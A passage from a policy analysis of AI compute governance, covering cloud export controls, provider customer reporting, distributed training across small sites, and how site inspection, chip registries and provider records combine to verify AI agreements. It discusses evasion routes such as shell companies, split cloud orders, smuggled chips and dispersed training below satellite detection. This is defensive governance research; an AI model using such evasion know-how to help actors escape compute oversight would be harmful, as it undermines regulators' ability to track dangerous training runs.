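Its legal basis is uncertain. The bureau had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service wasn't subject to export controls, and WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a new law, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority. The bureau now maintains that renting capacity to Chinese companies through third countries has been illegal since October 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes this position with some disbelief, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's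 assertions about past rentals "contestable". Companies that have relied on the earlier guidance have a strong reason to challenge those assertions.

#### Bills and company policy

The Remote Access Security Act, the new law the bureau wanted, would close both routes by treating remote access as an export, whether the data centre was abroad or in the United States. The House of Representatives has passed it but the Senate hasn't, and it will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

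According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a separate bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. This could help a provider that is already worried about a customer, but it would do little about a provider that would rather keep the revenue.

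Nvidia told buyers in November 2026 that it would no longer sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese firms. The bureau describes an older restriction that uses the same figure and covers a Chinese company that uses more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. Nvidia's limit is very loose as a monitoring threshold, because a provider with 100,000 chips could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies without exceeding it.

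#### The European Union and China

In the European Union, the AI Act places duties on companies that provide models and the Energy Efficiency Directive places them on data centres, so neither focuses on cloud customers. Reports under the directive include data traffic and the amount of data stored and processed, but only as totals for each site, and they don't identify customers. A regulator could use the reports to find a large data centre, but would then have to ask who its customers are.

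In 2024, Heim and colleagues listed China among the jurisdictions trying to impose new reporting requirements on AI companies and computing providers. Such reports would help the Chinese government, but a foreign state or an international inspectorate would benefit only if China agreed to share them.

### Privacy and competition

Customers may fear that provider reporting would expose confidential work or give governments a tool they could later misuse. Heim and colleagues reply that customers' identities and chip-hours reveal neither code nor training data, and that only a few very large customers would face scrutiny. They add that data protection laws such as the EU's mainly protect individuals and place fewer limits on data about companies.

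This is a good answer at a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which only well-funded developers can reach. It is weaker at 10²⁴ FLOP, which a start-up or a large university can reach by running a thousand H100s for a month. Chip-hours can also be commercially sensitive, since a sudden increase may reveal that a company is preparing a new model. Amazon and Google, which develop their own models, already have these figures for Anthropic, so a confidential report to a regulator would add little risk, but a database open to all providers would add a great deal.

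Foreign customers also have reason to worry about American surveillance. Tan points out that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the American government collect intelligence from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the country. Tan counts this as a possible argument for letting Chinese customers keep using these providers, because the United States might learn about Chinese AI that way. Chinese developers can follow the same reasoning, so a promise that the regulator will receive only chip-hours is unlikely to reassure them.

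Providers object to the cost. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because the duties would apply only to providers of large-scale AI computing and to workloads costing at least tens of millions of dollars. That argument doesn't apply to the American rule of 2026, which covers customers using 750 H100s, at a cost of only about $1 million a month at $2 per chip-hour. Small providers will have to investigate such customers, and may find it harder than Amazon or Google to pay for lawyers.

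Tan also reports concern that the checks could drive foreign data centres to buy Chinese chips, which would put those centres beyond American rules. China has too few advanced chips to export many now, so the risk is greater in later years. Host countries may also resent American rules for data centres in their territory. Heim and colleagues think oversight needs broad international adoption to work, because customers could otherwise move to countries with weaker rules.

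### Users that provider records miss

Developers that use their own company's chips, such as SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, have no outside provider. Heim and colleagues would count a technology company that supplies computing to itself as a provider, so that it couldn't escape the rules by not calling itself a customer. That would close the legal gap, but the records would come from the company under scrutiny. A regulator would have no independent figure to compare them with unless it inspected the site.

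Cloud providers' reports about their customers leave out a large part of the world's computing power. Even the companies that may rent out chips, which hold 16 million H100-equivalents by King's count, or about 80% of the total, use much of that capacity themselves or in their own laboratories.

Monitors also can't get records held in another country unless its government cooperates or the provider needs something from the monitor's country. For example, the United States can require providers in Malaysia to check their customers as a condition of buying Nvidia chips, but it has no similar leverage over a Chinese provider that rents out Huawei chips.

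An identity check can also miss the company that benefits from the computing. Tan warns that anonymous shell companies can hide a customer's real owners and that virtual private networks can disguise where it connects from. A permitted customer might use the chips to train a model for a restricted one. The American rule requires suppliers to look for such indirect access, but a chip supplier may be several contracts away from the company that benefits. Checking ownership registers and the source of payments would help, as it does in smuggling cases, though only where the registers are accurate.

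Finally, a customer can divide its orders between providers. If a company rented 10,000 H100s from each of ten providers for a month, each provider would record about 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of peak, although the total would be about 10²⁶. The American rule adds up computing power across "linked" data centres, which share resources and workloads as a single system, but not across unrelated ones. Heim and colleagues propose standardising reports so that a regulator could combine them. If the company used a different name with each provider, the regulator would first have to discover that the ten customers were the same company.

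## Training spread over many small sites

Satellite searches, site inspections and limits on cluster size all rely on the assumption that a large training run needs a large site. Ansari calls this assumption "increasingly fragile" because developers have begun to use distributed training, in which chips at several sites train one model. A monitor may find one of those sites and see only a small part of the run, or may find none of them.

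Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy debates often confuse training runs across several clusters with runs on machines that a community contributes. For a monitor, the size of each site matters most. Five linked campuses of several hundred megawatts each are still easy to find, but if a run used thousands of sites with a few chips apiece, each site would be far below the 10 MW at which satellite detection seems to stop working.

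### Why developers normally train in one place

During ordinary training, each group of chips processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's internal numbers, or parameters, should change. The groups then average their changes before the next step. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put links within a server at hundreds of gigabytes per second and links between servers at tens. Internet connections carry hundreds of megabits per second, about a thousand times less than the links between servers. No step can finish until the slowest participant has finished, so one bad link delays the whole run.

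Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long training would take if a developer ignored this. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters and took about 235,000 steps to train. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, the exchange at each step would take eight days, and the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

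Developers can reduce the traffic by exchanging updates less often. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a 2023 method, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. The original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. Developers can also compress each update by rounding the numbers or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later.

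Sites can reduce traffic by exchanging updates less often and by compressing them, and the two savings multiply. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), sites exchanged updates every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold, which together cut traffic by a factor of over 4,000. The sites computed for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates over ordinary internet connections.

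The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them wastes some of the work. According to Epoch AI, training on eight sites instead of one takes 1.5 times as much computing power to get the same result. If each further eightfold increase in sites multiplied that requirement by 1.5 again, a run on 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computing power as a run on one, but nobody has tested that extrapolation.

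### A few very large sites

Large companies have a different reason to spread out, since few places can supply several gigawatts of power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through a 10-gigawatt training run at 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. A 4,800 km ring of optical fibre would connect the sites. In about 100 days, they could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times larger than the largest run at the time.

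The sites would have to exchange updates about every five seconds. Epoch AI wanted each exchange to take at most a quarter of a second, so that the run would take no more than 5% longer than at a single site. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to go round the ring. Sending the updates for a model with 72 trillion parameters takes most of the remaining time, even at 6 petabits per second, which is 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. But the network would cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

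This design exists only on paper, and it assumes that engineers have solved how to coordinate chips within each site. Tests have been smaller. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions with links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, using a newer version of DiLoCo that keeps running when some hardware fails. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that, in simulations with frequent failures, this version achieved 88% useful training, compared with 58% for a conventional method.

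Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, because separate sites need more permits, more engineering and more links that can break. Above 10 gigawatts, it expects them to link sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

Monitors could find all of these sites. The smallest in Epoch AI's design is 30 times the size of the smallest site that satellites can apparently detect, and would have enough computing power to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run alone in under two weeks. Burying thousands of kilometres of fibre also requires permits in many places. But a monitor could measure each site correctly and still badly underestimate the run if it didn't know which sites were linked. Fibre contracts and permits are better evidence of those links than photographs of buildings.

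### What developers have trained over the internet

Much smaller sites can take part when the updates travel over ordinary internet connections. The table compares four models trained this way with Llama 2, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster. The training totals use a standard approximation:

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training data. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

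| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | not compared |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B (conventional) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

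Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that the method works. It roughly matches Llama 2 with a little over half the training compute, though it does worse on some tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the training data make the comparison imperfect. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far behind the current leading models. Even so, training Covenant-72B used almost half the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban a run.

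The run is weaker evidence about concealment. On average, about 17 sites contributed at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. That is roughly 340 H100-equivalents in total, which would draw about 0.3 MW at the Abilene campus's efficiency. Satellites could not have detected that much hardware even if it had all been in one building. The participants also weren't hiding, since they coordinated through a public blockchain.

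Most of the 330 machines that trained Pluralis-8B used consumer graphics cards, which most chip-tracking proposals leave out. Training took 40 days, although machines left the run 607 times. For each unit of computing power, the system processed 63% as much data as a conventional H100 cluster. Each machine held only part of the model, so an inspector who seized one wouldn't have obtained the whole model.

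At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet used about a thousandth as much computing power as the largest conventionally trained ones. That computing power had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, models trained over the internet would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that volunteers could supply enough chips to train frontier models over the internet. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak. A network as well funded as Bitcoin could reach about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. These comparisons suggest that internet training has room to grow, but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

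### What a determined developer could do

The forecast for volunteers doesn't apply to a rich company or a state that buys its own chips. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates this case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues. The simulated developer has up to 16 H100-equivalents at each site, the most that proposal would allow outside monitored facilities. The sites connect over the internet at 100 megabits per second, and the training run can last up to two years.

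The two-year limit comes from a formula for the longest run worth doing:

longest run in years = 1 ÷ (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)

A run longer than this would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips, better algorithms and more money. At recent growth rates, the formula puts the limit at about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow annual growth to 6% for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending, which raises the limit to 740 days. (The formula uses continuous growth rates, so 50% a year counts as 0.41.) The treaty would therefore make long runs more attractive, because starting later would bring less of an advantage.

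The efficiency column in the table shows how much of the computing remains useful after losses from compression and from averaging separate copies of the model. The next column also adjusts for the limited memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model on more data than is ideal.

| Target | Sites | Efficiency | Equivalent well-designed run in one place | Hardware cost |
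|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 80% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 37% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 625 | 15% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

At 10²⁵ FLOP, distributed training costs about three times as much as training at a single site. A company that could use a single site would have little reason to pay that much, but one determined to avoid the rules could afford it.

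For $3.8 billion, the developer would get a model about as good as one trained in one place with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a 2023 model. The table therefore doesn't support Rahman's conclusion that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models". Rahman considers the memory adjustment too harsh for models trained on moderately more data than is ideal, but the $3.8 billion model would use 51 times the ideal amount.

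At the other end of the table, the time limit matters more than distributed training does. A single permitted site running 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of full speed for two years would reach 8 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the proposed ban's threshold. With a six-month limit, the configurations in the table would complete only about a quarter of their targets, so the developer would need at least four times the hardware, though Rahman says this limit wouldn't change the overall result.

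The results for larger training runs are also extrapolations. Rahman based the efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model with up to 16 billion parameters, but the simulations use up to 250 times as many copies. Efficiency recovers at 10²⁶ FLOP only because the simulated developer splits each copy between two sites, and Rahman describes the estimates for this splitting as particularly sensitive. The simulation also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good data, more than anyone has collected from the open web. The figures for 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, the thresholds where the problem is most serious, are much closer to what developers have done.

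### Finding the people and the purchases

Rahman rates possible countermeasures separately against companies or other private groups and against states.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
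| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Capping internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |

The paper recommends the first four, along with financial investigation and ordinary intelligence work. The ratings are judgements, but most have clear reasons. A less efficient run needs more chips, which the developer has to obtain, and more sites need more people to install and repair the equipment. Internet traffic is much less helpful because it is mostly encrypted and the updates are small enough to fit within an ordinary home connection.

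Current proposals define a cluster only by its computing speed, but memory determines how large a model a site can hold. Rahman would therefore require registration above 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if the chips' total speed was below the speed limit. In the simulation, this memory limit raises the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half and requires roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

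Purchasing records would be most useful for detecting the largest runs. Rahman expects investigators to notice a private company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on AI hardware without declaring it. They are much less likely to notice spending of $1.6 million, and a two-site operation needs few staff who might report it. The countermeasures therefore work best at 10²⁶ FLOP and worst at the lower limit set by the strictest proposed ban.

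MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* says that these measures together make it "highly unlikely" that such an operation could stay secret. Rahman's paper gives a less confident assessment, rating none of them above medium against a state. Neither paper gives a probability of detection. MIRI's conclusion is reasonable if the operator is a company with thousands of sites, but poorly supported if it is a state with a few dozen.

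### Is the list of suspects short?

The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz think fears about distributed training are overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only around a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, even by combining several data centres. Governments could watch those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers could share information about customers who rent from several providers. Any fibre network between the sites would require visible construction.

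The ownership argument is strong for frontier models. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and a training run split between sites needs at least as many chips as a run at a single site, usually more.

But the list gets much longer as the threshold falls. Rahman's 10²⁵ FLOP run uses 544 chips of roughly H100 speed, and the 10²⁴ FLOP run uses 32. Smaller owners outside China have millions of H100-equivalents between them, so many of them could supply either run. Smugglers' customers could too. The argument about fibre is also somewhat weaker now, because Covenant-72B needed no new cables. Heim and Pilz were speaking when the largest model trained with DiLoCo had only 10 billion parameters.

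Transformer identifies reinforcement learning as a further complication. In this stage of training, the model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. Many machines can generate the attempts separately, so they need to exchange updates less often. For INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, the machines generating attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the model. If this stage's share of training compute keeps growing, developers will have less reason to keep all their chips together.

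Ansari reports the political scientist Milton Mueller's argument that AI computing power is "just distributed computing", which nobody could govern without controlling distributed computing as a whole. That would follow if any collection of ordinary computers could train a leading model. On present evidence they can't, and the specialised chips that can are still concentrated among a few owners.

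### The same capability from a smaller site

Each generation of leading models needs more computing power, so Heim and Pilz expected monitoring to get easier. But the computing power needed to match any particular older model keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut it by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Even at the slowest of those rates, the power needed to train a model with a given capability would soon fall below a fixed detection limit. Suppose training such a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. Finishing in a month would require about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 80 MW at Abilene's efficiency. After two years of threefold annual improvement, it would require about 11,000. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's fifth Omaha building in 2028, these would draw about 2 MW, well below the satellite limit.

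At 60-fold a year, the same model would need fewer than 30 H100-equivalents after two years. That rate may not last, but the wide range of rates makes it very uncertain how long a threshold will remain useful. To keep covering the same capability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold tenfold about every two years at the slowest rate and much more often at the fastest.

Whether training at small sites matters depends on what the monitor is worried about. A monitor that wants to know who has the most advanced model can keep watching large sites for as long as the leaders keep building them. Barnett is worried about models that reach a fixed level of danger, such as being able to automate AI research or help someone cause a catastrophe. Once one developer reaches that level at a large site, others will be able to reach it at smaller and smaller ones.

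A monitor also has to find a training run before it finishes. Finding out later where the model was trained would reveal who broke the rules, but wouldn't get rid of the model. According to Barnett, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and nobody has a way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

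Barnett therefore wants governments to act before they decide whether to restrict AI at all. They would register existing chips, keep chip manufacturing in a few places, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. The treaty Barnett has in mind would also restrict research into better algorithms and distributed training. Enforcing those restrictions would be much more intrusive than counting chips. Better algorithms are almost impossible to withdraw once published. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, so the paper supports acting early more than any particular deadline.

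### Effects on sites, chips and cloud providers

Spreading training over many small sites weakens site monitoring more than it weakens chip tracking or cloud provider reporting. Outside observers can't find small sites by their cooling equipment, and inspectors who reach one may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger run. Taking one site offline may not stop the run, because newer training methods can continue when some participants are missing. Rahman therefore recommends coordinated inspections of suspected sites.

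Strict enough limits on the connections between groups of chips would still help. In Rahman's simulation, reducing each site's connection from 100 to 10 megabits per second raises the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion. Inspectors could enforce such a limit inside declared inference sites, but a government couldn't realistically impose it on every internet customer.

Spreading training over many sites weakens chip tracking least, because tracking doesn't depend on how many chips are in one place. A complete registry would list 5,000 chips whether they were at one address or 300. Tracking can still miss unregistered chips, and distributed training makes those more useful because one run can combine different types of hardware. A run could use old chips, smuggled chips and perhaps consumer cards, even if no owner had enough of any one type.

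Distributed training makes it practical to train one model on chips rented from several cloud providers, each of which would see only its own part of the run. Barnett's proposal to steer small buyers towards renting would give providers records of more users, but a regulator would still have to combine the different providers' records.

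## The three points of control compared on the same facilities

Site inspection, chip tracking and cloud provider reporting would each miss different facilities if used alone. The table compares the three methods on eight facilities. Five are based on real cases: Google's Omaha campus (which Google DeepMind may use), the Abilene campus that OpenAI rents, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, Huawei's campus at Horinger, and the 2,300 Nvidia chips that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used in Indonesia. The other three are hypothetical: 5,000 smuggled H100s in one building, a company's private cluster of 1,000 H100s, and a government's classified data centre.

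The numbers stand for the five questions a monitor might ask: (1) does the facility exist, (2) how large is it, (3) who owns the chips, (4) who uses them, and (5) what do they run? Brackets mark a rough or partial answer, and a dash means no answer.

"Alone" means the monitor has satellite images, public documents and chip makers' sales records, but gets nothing from whoever runs the site, owns the chips or rents them out. "With help" means these companies admit inspectors, register their chips, answer location checks and report on their customers. "Refused" means no outside monitor can expect such help. Company announcements don't count, because companies can stop making them.

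| Facility | Site, alone | Site, with help | Chips, alone | Chips, with help | Provider, alone | Provider, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company's campus, used for its own models | 1, (2) | 1–3, (5) | (3) | 1–3 | – | (4), (5) |
| Campus rented to an AI developer | 1, (2) | 1–3, (5) | (3) | 1–3 | – | 1–4, (5) |
| Developer's own campus | 1, (2) | 1–3, (5) | (3) | 1–3 | – | – |
| Chinese campus with Chinese chips | 1, (2) | 1–3, (5) | – | 1–3 | – | 1–4, (5) |
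| Foreign cluster rented by a Chinese firm | – | 1–3, (5) | (3) | 1–3 | – | 1–4, (5) |
| 5,000 diverted chips | – | Refused | (2) | Refused | – | Refused |
| Private cluster of 1,000 chips | – | 1–3, (5) | (3) | 1–3 | – | – |
| Classified government site | (1), (2) | Refused | (3) | Refused | – | Refused |

These entries are judgements, and the "with help" columns describe rules that mostly don't exist yet. Without help, a monitor can't find out who uses the chips at any of the eight facilities, or what those users run. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) similarly concludes that satellites and intelligence can show the broad outline of another state's activities, such as its investment in chips and power, but give no reliable detail about its computations.

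Monitors can fully answer the fourth question only from providers' records, and only at three facilities. Google's entry is partial because the company can separate its outside customers' use from its own, but no independent party would confirm the figures. The first three campuses look much the same from above.

### Where the methods disagree most

At Horinger, nearly everything an outsider knows comes from observing the site, because Huawei doesn't publish its chip sales and no foreign government can make it report on its customers. If analysts misjudged from the images how many buildings were running, they would have no good second source to correct the mistake.

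The Indonesian cluster is the opposite case. At Abilene's efficiency, INF Tech's chips would draw less than 5 MW, so satellites could easily miss the building. The chips might also share a larger building with other tenants. A chip registry would correctly list them in Indonesia, but only the provider's records would show that the customer was Chinese, so a monitor that relied on the registry would find nothing wrong. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists renting abroad as a way to avoid checks based on location or shipments.

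A monitor may know that the 5,000 chips were diverted but not where they are. They are hard to find because they use relatively little power. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes. The holder has no reason to rent the chips to strangers, so a cloud provider's report is unlikely to mention them. Losing track of them matters because that many chips could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about two months.

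A monitor may know where a classified site is and still be unable to enter it. Scher and Thiergart consider a rule requiring countries to declare every data centre above a certain size, such as 5 MW. They point out that the rule would also cover buildings that run a government's secret networks, even though most of these buildings probably have no AI chips. They cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI.

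This is one of their reasons for tracking chips instead. If a complete registry showed that a government agency had no AI chips, inspectors would have little reason to ask to enter its data centres. But the registry can't resolve the harder case, where the agency has thousands of AI chips and won't let anyone see what they're used for.

### Do the methods add up?

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* compares a combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one method's strengths cover another's weaknesses. A calculation with invented numbers shows when this works. Suppose site monitoring misses 30% of facilities, chip tracking misses 20% and provider reports miss 50%. If the misses are independent, the share that escapes all three is

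0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%.

Independence means that a facility that escapes one method is no more likely than any other to escape the rest. That is false for a site whose owner uses its own untracked chips. Chip tracking and provider reports both miss such a site every time, so the calculation becomes

0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3, or 30%.

If the site is also too small for satellites to recognise, the monitor will miss it altogether.

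A small share of such sites can account for most of the facilities a monitor misses. If 900 of 1,000 facilities fit the first calculation and 100 fit the second, the monitor misses 27 of the 900 and 30 of the 100.

Measuring each method separately, however carefully, wouldn't show how often they miss the same facilities. Across all 1,000 facilities, site monitoring would miss 30% on average, chip tracking 28% and provider reports 55%. Multiplying these rates gives 4.6%, or 46 facilities, but the monitor would actually miss 57. Under an agreement the error would probably be larger, because violators would prefer the kind of site that two methods can't see.

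The methods also complement each other by providing different information about the same facility. At Abilene, satellite images show the size, sellers' records can identify Oracle as the buyer of the chips, and Oracle's records can identify OpenAI as the user. But combining the methods this way gives the monitor no backup. If Oracle reported the wrong customer, neither a satellite image nor a chip registry would reveal the mistake.

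Baker and colleagues designed their system to provide such backups. It has six layers: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They call the layers "largely independent" and argue that each, if fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. They treat satellite images as a less robust supplement.

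The claim that the layers fail independently is convincing for some pairs. A security flaw in a chip, for example, doesn't make the staff any less likely to report a violation. The claim is less convincing for whistleblowing and interviews, because a small and loyal staff could defeat both. The three technical layers would also all miss old, undeclared chips, which would have no taps, meters or approved software. Monitors would then depend on people and intelligence gathering.

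Koopmanschap and Barten instead divide the work into three tasks: stopping registered facilities from breaking the rules, bringing all new chips into registered facilities, and finding the chips that are already hidden. All three must succeed, but doing one well can make another easier. If monitors track every new chip, they only have to search for hidden chips when the agreement begins, because no more can reach hidden sites later.

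This describes how sites and chips fit together better than the Swiss cheese model does. It also shows what deserves the most attention as compute thresholds fall. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail first, but they don't conclude that most research should go to that search, since progress on the other two tasks may be easier.

### How one result directs the next check

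Suppose a registry lists 20,000 H100s at a company and an audit finds 15,000. The shortfall doesn't prove a violation, but it tells the monitor what to look for:

1. Invoices and customs records may show where the missing chips went after the last confirmed count.
2. If the chips used to answer location checks, the registry shows when each one stopped and roughly where it was.
3. The monitor then knows to look for about 6 MW of unexplained demand in that region. Electricity records can produce a list of candidates, and satellite images can remove those that are plainly something else.
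4. Inspectors ask to visit the remaining candidates at short notice and compare any chips they find with the missing serial numbers.

Satellite images don't reliably reveal data centres as small as 6 MW, but they are still helpful when used in this order, because examining 20 buildings closely is easier than searching a whole country.

A check can also start with the site. If images show a new building with enough cooling for 50 MW, but the registry lists no AI chips there, the building may contain ordinary servers or unregistered AI chips. Inspectors could find out which in a single visit. Without the registry, the monitor would have no particular reason to choose this building over other new data centres.

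A monitor can check the registry against providers' bills. A provider with 10,000 registered chips can sell at most 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If it bills customers for 9 million, it must have had at least 12,500 chips, and the monitor can ask about the other 2,500. Billing for fewer than 7.2 million wouldn't show that the provider has fewer chips than it registered, because some may be idle.

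*Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests using a whistleblower's report to trigger an inspection and to tell the inspectors where to look. Financial records can help check whether the report is true before anyone requests a visit. Satellite images are also useful when the tip comes from a spy agency, because a government often can't reveal a secret source to other countries but can show them a photograph of the building.

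The main difficulty is that different parties hold these records. In the example of the missing H100s, an international inspectorate might hold the registry, a transit country the customs records and a local utility the electricity data. If any of them refuses to share its records, the search can stop.

### Whose consent, and whose secrets

A state can buy satellite images and study its own customs records without anyone's permission. Inspections need the host country's agreement, and chip location checks need the cooperation of the countries and companies that make the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts its ten methods by whose cooperation they need, but doesn't include reports by cloud providers among them.

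That omission is common in work on treaties. Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed eight sets of proposals for international agreements or their verification. Seven include on-site inspectors, seven include a registry of chip locations and six include satellites. Only two would make cloud providers check their customers' identities, although five include some reporting of how much computing power people use.

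Ansari likewise recommends providers' records and identity checks for domestic regulation, but leaves them out of the core tools for a treaty. Providers answer to their own governments, so a rival state has little reason to trust the figures they give their regulators.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board is more hopeful than Ansari. Under the scheme it describes, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the cloud provider would confirm the notification before giving the developer access to the chips. The Board considers this technically feasible but doesn't address the political problems, which explains much of its difference from Ansari. The scheme would suit allies whose companies already work together, but the United States and China would each still need a way to check the other's providers.

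Monitors need more secret information to answer more detailed questions. A location check reveals a chip's region. A registry reveals how much computing power each owner has, and a cloud provider's report adds who the customers are and how they use it. Checking the computing work itself may require access to a developer's code, which Scher and Thiergart think could become as sensitive for governments as the location of nuclear weapons.

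The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the simpler facts, such as a facility's location or computing capacity, may reveal other strategic information. A company can usually accept its regulator knowing how many chips it has, but a military may not accept a rival knowing the same about a particular base.

### How soon each method could work

Assessments of the same method sometimes give quite different answers about whether it is ready.

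| Method | *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) | Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Ansari (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Already in use for monitoring states | Under a year | No separate rating |
| Counting chips on site | Expertise exists, standards undecided | Under a year | Deployable now |
| Chip registry | No separate rating | Under a year | Near-term |
| Location by signal delay | Hardware needs more research | 2 to 4 years | Near-term, using software |

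The ratings are closest for ordinary inspection and furthest apart for location checks. One reason is that the assessments assume different opponents. Scher and Thiergart assume a state willing to spend billions of dollars to evade the rules, so they allow time to develop and test chips that protect their secret keys. Ansari rates the software version separately from the tamper-resistant version and classifies the tamper-resistant version as still requiring research.

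A similar difference explains why Scher and Thiergart say states could act very soon, while Harack and colleagues judge that countries couldn't currently verify rules on what data centres compute but could after five years of serious effort. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume hard conditions, including militaries that use AI for secret work and expect to keep it secret. Scher and Thiergart assume inspectors will have more access.

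The experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed even more about how hard it would be to build hardware checks that rival states could trust. The most optimistic estimate was two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic was that it couldn't be done.

Waiting could also make hardware checks harder to require. Ansari estimates that the most demanding checks need six to eight years or more to become widespread. The concentration of chip manufacturing, which would let governments require such checks in new chips, might last only until sometime between 2032 and 2036. These dates are rough projections, but they leave little time for delay. A registry and site visits could begin much earlier, and the registry would also show which older chips still needed monitoring devices.

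### Warnings and false alarms

Site monitoring gives the earliest warning of new capacity, sometimes years before a building opens, but it provides little information about when a particular training run begins.

Cloud providers can warn monitors of the training run itself, but a monthly report might arrive after a fast run had finished. Monitors would learn of the run sooner from a running total of chip-hours, and sooner still under the UN Board's notification scheme.

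Chip tracking falls between site inspection and cloud provider reporting in how early it can give warning. A location check could flag a suspicious chip within days, while a physical audit might find it missing months later. Either warning could still come before the chips are used if the new holder needs time to install them. If the chips are already in a working cluster abroad, the warning may come after the training run.

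All three methods produce false alarms. Ansari found no published study that gives a false-alarm rate for detecting training from electricity use. Without that rate, a regulator can't say how strongly an unusual power reading indicates training.

The consequences of a false alarm also differ. A cloud provider can usually deal with an alarm by asking its customer to explain. An inspectorate that wrongly suspects a foreign building may have to demand entry from a government, which could damage relations or use up one of a limited number of visits. A method for choosing sites to inspect therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate than one for choosing customers to question, unless other evidence can first narrow the list.

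### Cost, and who bears it

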